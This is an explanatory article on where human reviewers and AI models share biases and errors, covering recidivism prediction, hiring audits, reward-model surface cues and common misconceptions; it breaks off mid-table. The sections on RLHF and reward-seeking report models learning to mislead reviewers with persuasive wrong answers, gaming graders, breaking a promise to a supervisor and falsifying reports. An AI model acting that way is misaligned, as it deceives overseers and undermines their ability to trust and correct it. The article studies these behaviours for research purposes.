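The rearrest figures may be biased. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* that police may arrest people more often in heavily policed communities, while other people commit crimes without being caught. Participants were also told after each answer whether it was "correct", so they were learning to predict the same flawed label.

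Tan and colleagues also compared the predictions case by case:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.0% | 15.9% |
| People wrong | 16.2% | 18.9% |

COMPAS and people were both wrong on 18.9% of defendants, compared with the roughly 12% expected if their errors were independent. Kappa is about 0.29. People were right on 46% of the defendants that COMPAS got wrong, compared with 65% overall.

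A shared cause is plausible, because Tan and colleagues found that prior convictions and age mattered most to both people and COMPAS. Both did well on easy cases, such as young defendants with long records and older ones with almost none. The defendants both got wrong looked much like those one or both got right, so nothing in the descriptions identified them in advance. The researchers also trained models to combine the two predictions where they disagreed, but any improvement over the best model using only the human score was within the margin of error. People and COMPAS made different errors, but nobody could tell from the available information which to believe when they disagreed.

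The comparison also depends on the feedback participants received, since a judge may never learn whether a prediction was right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people, some of whom got no feedback. Feedback made little difference on Dressel and Farid's defendants. People were right 64% of the time with it and 62% without, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

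The result changed when Lin and colleagues asked about rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. COMPAS's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody will be rearrested would also score 89%. Comparing rankings avoids this problem. In another set of cases where reoffending was rare, participants who had fuller descriptions but no feedback ranked people by risk. The half they ranked as riskier contained 58% of those who reoffended, barely better than chance, while the half ranked as riskier by the risk tool used there contained 74%.

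If a tool rates almost everyone low risk, its errors are mostly missed reoffenders, while people who overestimate risk mostly raise false alarms. The tool and the people would share fewer errors than in the original data, but the extra alarms would make human review expensive. Kappa from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another where reoffending is rarer or feedback is missing.

### Language models on the same defendants

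Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave the same 1,000 defendant descriptions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. The models gave the same answer as the human majority for 83–87% of defendants. They agreed with COMPAS on only 60–67%, while people agreed with COMPAS on 69%.

The models were about as accurate as COMPAS or slightly less so. If a model is right on 64% of defendants and people on 67%, and they agree on 85%, then both are wrong on about 27%. People would then be right in only a quarter of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with nearly half of those COMPAS gets wrong. Replacing COMPAS with one of these language models would barely change accuracy, but it would make human reviewers much less useful.

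Despite the high agreement, the biases differed. People and COMPAS predicted reoffending about as often as it happened, whereas the language models predicted it too often. The models overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants, less for white defendants and least for Black defendants, although they still predicted reoffending most often for Black defendants. A study limited to Black and white defendants would have missed the largest discrepancy.

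Adding the COMPAS score to the models' prompt improved accuracy more than adding the human prediction did, which makes sense if the human prediction mostly repeated information the models already had. These were 2024 models, so the figures are a reason to test a current model but can't be used to predict how it will behave.

### Hiring audits with the opposite bias

Hiring shows that a model may not be biased in the same direction as people. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Applications with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to get a response than those with distinctively white names.

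Language models did not simply reproduce this pattern. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models favoured women over men with similar qualifications but scored Black men lower than white men. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV for the same job. They picked the woman 56.9% of the time, averaged over versions with the names swapped.

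The direction of a model's bias may also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the same models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. An audit that uses only a simple prompt could therefore miss bias that appears in real use.

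These results are evidence against the idea that training on human text just copies human bias. Later training may have overcorrected some biases, though the audits don't establish that. Opposite biases make a person and a model more independent but don't make the combined process fair. Suppose a model screens half the applicants and favours Black candidates, while people screen the other half and favour white ones. The overall selection rates could be equal even though applicants of both races lost jobs because of their names.

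### When reviewers take over a model's bias

Reviewers whose biases initially differ from a model's can come to share the model's biases. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked sadder or happier on average. People answered "sad" 53% of the time, and a network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. When the correct answer is hard to tell from the picture, a network can reduce its training error by predicting the more common label, which amplifies a slight bias in the labels. New participants who saw the network's answers then became more likely to answer "sad".

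The same study found the effect with a social bias. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced mostly white men when asked for pictures of financial managers. After participants saw such pictures, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager about 38% of the time, up from 32%.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, so testing them alone would have made them seem like an unbiased check. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Even some people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant were affected. Taking an Implicit Association Test beforehand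 made people only 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

People may follow a model more closely for some groups than for others. Mallari, Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a risk tool's predictions raised their own estimates for Black defendants in particular. A tool can therefore increase bias even if its scores are the same for both groups. If an employer trains a new model on reviewers' decisions, the bias the reviewers took from the old model becomes part of the labels.

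### Testing with only the group cue changed

An evaluator can test for shared bias by taking real cases from the task, making two versions of each that differ only in a group cue, such as the name on a résumé, and giving them to both the model and the people who will review its work. The model can judge both versions in separate sessions, but each person should see only one version of each case, because someone who sees the same résumé under two names will guess the purpose of the test.

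The cue needs a proper control. When Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues added a photograph matching the defendant's race and sex, the language models' predictions changed. But a blank placeholder image had almost the same effect, so the models were reacting mainly to the presence of an image. Comparing a photograph with no photograph would have made this look like racial bias. The test should compare two photographs or two names. It should also include swaps within the same group, such as one typically white name for another, to show how much decisions vary for reasons unrelated to the group.

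The altered case must still have the same correct answer. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges by adding irrelevant cues, including race and gender, to pairs of answers that people have already compared. A separate model checks that the better answer is still better. The bias score counts only the pairs that the judge got right before the change, which separates bias from lack of knowledge. In a test of human review, though, the cases the model got wrong at first are worth keeping, because reviewers will have to deal with those too.

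A bias test should show reviewers a social cue, such as race, in the same form they will see it at work. In an experiment with 1,600 people, Mallari, Tan and colleagues found that neither a race label nor a photograph alone changed predictions of reoffending. Showing both lowered the share of defendants predicted to reoffend from about 55% to 53%, with a significant change only among female participants. In a follow-up that varied race while controlling for the rest of the profile, women again rated Black defendants as less likely to reoffend than white ones. Yet individual participants in Dressel and Farid's study, who did not see race, made more false-positive errors about Black defendants than about white ones. The direction of human bias can thus depend on who the reviewers are, what they see and which measure the tester uses.

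The comparison should cover the direction of the bias, then its size, and then which cases it affects. Suppose that changing the name on 1,000 applications from a Black-sounding to a white-sounding one turns 60 rejections into approvals and 10 approvals into rejections, both for the model and for a human panel. Each has a net bias of 5 percentage points towards white-sounding names, whether or not the name affects the same applications for both. If it affects the same 70, the panel will offer little protection against the model's bias. If the affected applications are unrelated, only about five will coincide, and the name won't sway the panel on the other 65 where it sways the model.

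Measuring a name's effect on individual cases takes many people. With 20 people per version and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error for one application is about 31 percentage points either way. Running the model first reduces the number needed, because most human judgements can then go to the cases where the name changed the model's decision. The trial should also include a random sample of the other cases, to detect biases that only the reviewers have. Half the reviewers should see the model's recommendation before deciding. If they catch fewer of its biased decisions than the other half, reviewers should record their own decision before they see the model's.

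Changing the cue cannot detect bias that enters through other information or through the choice of what to predict. Swapping the race in a patient's file would not have changed a cost prediction that never used race. So the tester also has to compare error rates between real groups, using a better measure of what matters, such as the number of chronic illnesses instead of the cost of treating them.

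## Checking whether both judges follow length, layout and tone

A surface cue is a feature, such as length, layout or tone, that a judge uses in place of the quality being judged. To test for one, a tester makes two versions of an answer that differ only in that cue, then compares which version people and models each prefer.

People's preferences are used to train reward models, which are used to train the language models that people review. A bias toward long or flattering answers can therefore end up in the human reviewer, the automatic judge and the model under review.

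### Two answers that differ in one cue

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five cues: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, flattery and vagueness. One question is about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer gives three benefits in a sentence, and the structured version puts the same three in a numbered list. A flattering version begins by telling the user they are absolutely right to ask.

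A language model made each pair by rewriting an existing answer to add the cue, then rewriting the result to remove it. The two rewrites are compared with each other rather than with the original, so any other changes the model tends to make when rewriting should appear in both versions.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the majority counted as the human preference. The researchers compared these preferences with those of four reward models, which give each answer a score, and three LLM judges. They used two measures:

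skew = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the altered answer

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model contradicts the human majority

Skew describes one judge, while miscalibration compares two. Suppose people prefer the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs and a model prefers it in 80. Depending on which pairs these are, miscalibration can be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and it would be 50% if the two preferences were unrelated. For a review, the most important figure is how often both judges fall for the cue, which follows from the other measures:

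both prefer the altered answer = (human skew + model skew − miscalibration) / 2

In the example with unrelated preferences, this gives (50 + 80 − 50) / 2, or 40% of pairs.

### What people and models preferred

Across the five cues, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. On average, the presence of a cue correlated weakly and negatively with people's preferences (−0.12), but more strongly and positively with the reward models' preferences (+0.36). This is evidence against a general shared weakness for surface cues, although the results differed greatly between the five cues.

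People and reward models agreed more on layout than on any other cue. The models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. People chose it about as often, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. By the formula above, both preferred the structured answer in roughly four-fifths of pairs. If a reward model favours a weak answer because a list makes it look better organised than it is, a human reviewer is unlikely to correct the error.

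People and reward models each chose the flattering answer in about half of the pairs, but they disagreed in 40.6% of pairs. Both chose it in about 30%, only slightly more than the 25% expected if their preferences were unrelated. LLM judges were much more susceptible, choosing the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time.

The reward models' preferences differed from people's in more than half of the pairs on jargon and vagueness. A human reviewer is most useful for judging these two features, because people often reject what the reward model scores highly.

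Some of the miscalibration may come from the method. Participants could call a pair a tie, but unless a majority chose the altered answer, the formula counts them as having voted against it. A model that picks the altered answer is then counted as contradicting people even if they saw no difference. A majority of three people is also noisy when the choice is close, so a second panel would disagree with the first on some pairs.

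The pairs don't always isolate the cue either. In the published example for length, the longer answer adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. The vague answer leaves out facts that the plain one contains, so a judge who prefers the plain one is judging content.

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length on natural answers. People and three models listened to pairs of spoken replies and chose the better one. People picked the longer reply 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one. The difference was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and only 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the paper compares people with LLM judges, it uses only the figure for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, the most biased of the three.

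The margins of error for people and Qwen-Omni-Turbo overlap, so the study is only weak evidence that LLM judges favour length more than people do. It is better evidence that people also favour length. Some of that preference may be justified, because nobody padded these replies and a longer one may contain more information. Du and colleagues found that very short replies scored poorly, but length beyond a certain minimum added little to the score.

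### Putting the cue on the worse answer and then on the better one

When two answers are equally good, preferring the one formatted as a list is a matter of taste, not an error. To count errors, a tester needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CALM, a set of tests along these lines. In its test for length, a language model pads the worse answer without improving it. An LLM judge that switches to the padded answer has made an error, and the padding is the likely cause. Ye and colleagues left out human judges to save money and avoid subjective assessments, so CALM can't show whether people make the same errors.

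A judge may also be biased against a cue, and CALM's design then makes the judge look better than it is. If a judge is biased against padding, padding the worse answer helps it choose correctly. The bias can cause errors when the better answer is padded.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested several cues on both the better and the worse answer. It covered seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The effect of an invented citation depended on which answer had it. The typical typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was in the better one.

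The researchers also sent the unaltered prompts twice, since a judge may change its verdict for no reason. They counted a judge as biased only if the cue changed at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than repetition did, allowing for the margin of error.

By this standard, length bias has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two older judges in the study, scored padded answers higher. All five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked them down, although the prompt told them to ignore length. If human reviewers still favour longer answers, they and the newer LLM judges now err in opposite directions on length, which makes them more independent, though both are still biased.

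Tone still sways current judges. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were also biased on this test.

Some of these changed verdicts may not be errors. Both answers in this set are correct, and one is better because it is clearer and more coherent. A fearful rewrite may make that answer less clear, so that the other really is preferable. The prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in which LLM verdicts changed, so some rewrites affected almost every judge and others almost none. As Lukassen and colleagues point out, only human judgements of the same items could distinguish a shared bias from an answer that the rewrite made worse.

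Someone testing a real review process can combine the two designs. People and models would judge the same pairs, each with a known better answer. The cue would be on the worse answer in half of the pairs and on the better one in the rest, and each person would see only one version of a pair. The tester could then count, for each cue, the pairs that both people and models got wrong, which none of these studies does.

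### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

The four reward models had all learned from the same collection of human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from that collection. When only one of the two answers was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

A reward model turns such percentages into scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

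P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two answers differ only in layout and people choose the list 65.5% of the time, the list's score must be 0.64 higher. For jargon, the same calculation gives an advantage of 0.18. But a reward model used as a judge always picks the answer with the higher score, so when nothing else distinguishes two answers, it will pick the one with the list, or the one with jargon, every time. This rule turns a mild preference into an absolute one, even though the scores correctly reflect how often people prefer each feature.

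This calculation fits jargon better than layout. People liked lists even more in the controlled pairs than in the training data, where the structured answer may have been worse in other ways. The reward models had therefore learned a strong human preference that the 65.5% understates. People's preference for jargon was weaker in the controlled pairs than in the training data. They may have chosen technical answers in the training data because, for example, experts wrote better answers, and a reward model can learn from such choices to reward the jargon itself.

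Training a language model on the scores amplifies the preference again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for models that agree with a user's false belief, though their mathematics applies to any feature. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

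Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are lists before training, and lists score 0.64 higher than equally good prose. With β at 1, lists make up 65.5% of the answers after training, which matches the human preference. The share rises to 87% with β at 3 and 96% with β at 5.

Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect. If a developer draws four answers that differ only in layout and keeps the one with the highest score, the chosen answer will be a list 94% of the time.

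Shapira and colleagues prove that weak training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Strong training can have the same effect even when agreeing answers score lower on average, if a few of them score extremely high. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore miss the problem. The size of the effect also depends on the original model, because training has little to amplify if that model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

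The theory requires people to have some preference for agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of preference data which found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

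### Approval without correctness

Training on human approval involves three quantities: the correctness of an answer, its approval by a human reviewer who usually has limited time, and the reward, which is an automatic imitation of that approval. Developers use the reward because asking a person about every training answer would be too expensive. Training increases the reward directly. Approval should rise too if the imitation is good, but correctness rises only as far as reviewers can recognise it.

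*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured all three on small, now outdated models. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The reviewers, 35 experienced readers, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the reviewers were ten students who knew the programming language. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

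The reading task used two rewards, one trained on people's assessments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming task had too little human data to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that reviewers relied on a few simple tests, so the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

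Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness hardly changed. Reviewers also approved many more wrong answers. The last two columns compare questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
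| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, reviewers caught 35% of the wrong answers, down from 59% and worse than guessing between the two options.

The reviewers remained careful, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones. Their comments suggest that the answers had become more persuasive. Before training, a wrong argument might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the reviewer wrote. One passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

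### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the blog site of ICLR, a machine learning conference, traces much of the reading result to the training set-up. The training code cut each story off so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

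They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full story and replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real reviewers can't check a long document for every answer. They stand by their conclusion but accept that people may disagree about whether the set-up counts as ordinary training.

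Reviewers did approve more wrong answers after this training, but the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether false approvals would still rise on the questions their improved model gets wrong. They also found that inputs were cut off in roughly a third of the programming problems, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

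They accept that, in general, training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, described earlier, fits that pattern. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger is greatest when neither the reward model nor the reviewer can check an answer against the facts.

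### Why the reviewer and the reward model miss the same errors

A reward model learns some mistakes from the people whose preferences it was trained on and adds others of its own. Reviewers can catch the mistakes it adds, such as overrating jargon, but they tend to repeat the ones it learned from people. Training on approval therefore leaves a disproportionate share of errors that reviewers miss.

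Suppose a model can produce 1,000 different wrong answers, and reviewers would miss 100 of them. The reward model learned from similar people, so it gives high scores to 90 of those 100. It also mistakenly gives high scores to 90 of the other 900. Training favours these 180 high-scoring wrong answers, and reviewers miss half of them. If the model's only remaining wrong answers are these 180, given equally often, reviewers will catch 50% of its wrong answers instead of 90%, even if they are just as careful and the model makes fewer errors overall.

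Wen and colleagues' programming task shows that a reward can miss the same errors as human reviewers without learning from their verdicts. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in the pilot study, and the reward also consisted of two simple tests. A program that failed only on unusual inputs could pass both sets of tests. Both missed these errors because of the tests they used, so adding another reviewer with the same habits would have helped little.

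This also explains why approval rates are a poor measure of progress. If a developer trains a model on a reward learned from people and then asks similar people whether the model has improved, the evaluation has the same blind spots as the training.

### When a model pursues the grader's approval

In the explanation above, training favours whatever happens to score well. A model might also learn a more general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes.

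To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

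A version of o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions was therefore 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. It also widened in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

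The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, though the increase was less certain on some tests. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. All the model versions tested came from a run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model.

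These experiments used an automatic code grader, so applying the result to human review requires a further inference. If a reward model imitates people, a model that learns to optimize for the reward model's score will also be optimizing for human approval, including approval of answers that only look right. It could then use persuasive features that nobody has thought to include in a test of surface cues.

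The result also makes honesty harder to test. A model may answer honestly in an evaluation only because it treats honesty as what the evaluation rewards. In that case, its answer is weak evidence of how honest it will be in work that nobody grades.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Statistical adjustment can reduce the effect of length on an LLM judge's results. Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) applied it to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares models' answers. They estimated how much the difference in length affected the judge's choices, then calculated the results as if the answers had been equally long. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This means the judge had favoured length more than people did. But the human votes may also be biased towards length, and measuring the judge's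 agreement with them can't detect that bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried training reward models on counter-examples. They took human comparisons in which neither answer showed a given cue, and had GPT-4o add the cue to the answer people had rejected. The reward models then learned from pairs in which the answer with the cue was always the worse one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The effect varied by cue:

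| Cue | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The training worked best on the cues that reward models favored and people did not. Before training, the reward models favored lists as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so discouraging these cues moved the models away from human preferences. Whether that is a failure depends on the aim. The miscalibration measure treats the human majority as correct, so a reward model that is less swayed by flattery than people are will score worse on it. To assess a bias that people share, a developer needs a measure based on the quality of the answers.

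Wen and colleagues did not test the obvious remedy of giving reviewers more time. Three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers to their reading questions, so careful readers can evidently answer them. But that doesn't show how much extra time would help someone who has just read a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. A trial could measure this by giving some reviewers three minutes and others half an hour with the same wrong answers.

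Checking against facts has the best evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated approval, and had people review 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. In the reading task, the explanations became less convincing because training no longer rewarded persuasion, and reviewers more often said they were unsure. The replication by Chandna and colleagues also supports checking against facts, since accuracy rose substantially once both the reward model and the language model could see the story.

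Such checks need to cover more than the reviewer would think to look at. The benchmark averaged 34 tests per programming problem, far more than the reviewers wrote, so it exposed faults in programs they had approved. Someone setting up a review can keep some tests or source documents out of training and use them only to check answers that both the reviewer and the reward model have accepted.

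## Finding questions and puzzles that both get wrong

Length and tone can sway a judge on any question, but other errors depend on the question itself. It may touch on a common misconception, offer a tempting wrong option, or allow a simple rule that fits only part of the evidence. Such questions are a good place to look for errors that people and models share, because they can mislead people, and a model trained on human text may have learned to go wrong for the same reason.

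A tester should choose items for the trap they contain, not because both judges have already failed on them. If a person and a model each independently miss 20% of 1,000 questions, they will both miss about 40. If the tester keeps only those 40, the two will appear to share every error, although the overlap is due to chance. A new person with the same error rate would miss only about eight of them. The tester should therefore measure shared errors with new judges, and include a control version of each item that removes the trap and changes as little else as possible.

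### Falsehoods learned from people

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on 38 subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They give two reasons why a language model might answer falsely. The first is that it may have learned too little. When asked for 1,241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812, but the product is 152,643. The second is that it may have learned to repeat false claims in its training text. People often write that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that is good at predicting text will tend to give that answer. The paper calls a false answer that is likely given the training text an imitative falsehood.

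Larger models should make fewer errors of ignorance but more imitative falsehoods, and early results fitted this prediction. The smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative answer about breaking a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In most of the model families tested, the largest models were the least truthful.

Odd phrasing might also have confused the larger models, so the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these trivia questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Both results suggest that the misconceptions caused most of the errors.

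GPT-3's best score was 58%, against 94% for one human participant who had internet access and about two minutes per question. The human score shows that someone who looks things up can avoid these falsehoods, but it doesn't measure how often an unaided reviewer would make the same errors as GPT-3. The questions also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers dropped questions that the model consistently got right, which left 437, and used what they had learned to write the other 380.

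### How later models handle misconceptions

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, was probably close to human level. They attribute part of the change to later training that rewards truthful answers. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) reports more recent scores of 73% to 82% for five models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. None of the five is among the leading commercial models, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current performance.

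Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA also need careful interpretation. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. For example, several wrong options might paraphrase one another, which makes the odd one out a good guess. Evans and colleagues therefore introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer, matched where possible in length and format. Models performed similarly on both versions, so they had probably not relied much on patterns in the answer options.

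On some lists of misconceptions, people now do much worse than models. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 false statements, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. The models accepted 8% to 24% of the statements, while people in an earlier study had accepted 51% to 63%. So a person and one of these models could both be wrong about at most 24% of the statements, and a typical person who overruled the model would usually be wrong.

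Adding "I truly believe" before the myth generally made the models more likely to accept it. Koopman and Zuccon also had a model write a passage in favour of each myth and added that passage to the prompt. Three of the four models then accepted 41% to 65% of the myths, about as many as people do. A reviewer who asks a model to check a claim should therefore not say that they believe it or include arguments for it.

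*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports the opposite result for statements about autism, with error rates of 44.8% for three models and 36.2% for 178 people in Spain. The human figure is hard to interpret because the paper's results for individual statements average only about 24% errors. Models were better than people at rejecting the myth that screen use causes autism, while people were better at rejecting the myth that autistic people have no empathy. But the paper gives no results for models on individual statements, so this is only a hint that people and models make errors on different items.

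Questions based on well-known misconceptions may produce too few errors to compare. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), five models answered ten questions based on misconceptions about MRI scanning. Claude Opus 4.6 got them all right. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only one, the same question for both, and the other two models also missed it. A tester working with current models will probably need less familiar misconceptions from the reviewers' own field.

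### The students' favourite wrong option

Exams are a useful source of tempting wrong options because students' answers show which ones tempt people. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six subjects, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. On average, 60.5% of students chose the correct option. The researchers gave the questions to ten models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

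When a model answered wrongly, it picked the wrong option most popular with students 49% to 59% of the time, compared with one third by chance. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors and the largest made 435, but the share of errors that matched the students' most popular one differed much less, at 52% and 59%. Liu and colleagues also compared the probability that a model gave each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. The correlation was only 0.28 to 0.37 for the five larger models whose figures they list.

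These figures seem to conflict, partly because neither is compared with the right baseline. Guessing is too low a standard, and perfect agreement is too high because students don't all make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 30% of students choose wrong option B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, so B accounts for 46% of the wrong answers. A model that chose B in 55% of its errors would therefore choose the most common wrong answer more often than students who got the question wrong did.

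The same applies to the correlation. If a student's choice is scored as 1 for the wrong option they chose and 0 for the other two, the correlation between one student's choice and the class's choices averages only 0.20 in this example. A model's correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 therefore doesn't show that it resembles the class less than a student does. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it can divide its probability among the options while a student has to pick one.

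The example can't show how student-like the models are, because that depends on how errors were spread across the real questions. If nearly all the students who got a question wrong chose the same option, a student's errors would match the most common wrong option almost every time, and 59% would be a poor score. A tester with the individual answers can measure how often students match it by setting aside one student at a time, finding the most common wrong option among the rest, and counting how often the student's errors match. The tester should then score the model the same way.

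How often the models' errors match the students' also depends on how the models answer. In the results above, the model saw all four options and chose a letter. Liu and colleagues also calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option after seeing only the question. Measured this way, the models' errors matched the students' most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time. Students compare the options before choosing, so some of the resemblance may come from comparing them. If the model and reviewer will write their own answers at work, a trial with lettered options could overstate how often their wrong answers match.

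Liu and colleagues look only at which option a model chooses when it answers incorrectly. Even if models' wrong choices matched students' perfectly, that would not show whether the two miss the same questions. A reviewer who would have answered correctly can still catch the model's error, even if its choice tempts other people.

### Believable conclusions

Some traps predict which items a judge will miss. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, but people's judgements of validity also depend on whether they believe the conclusion. The standard way to separate logic from belief is to vary both:

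| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
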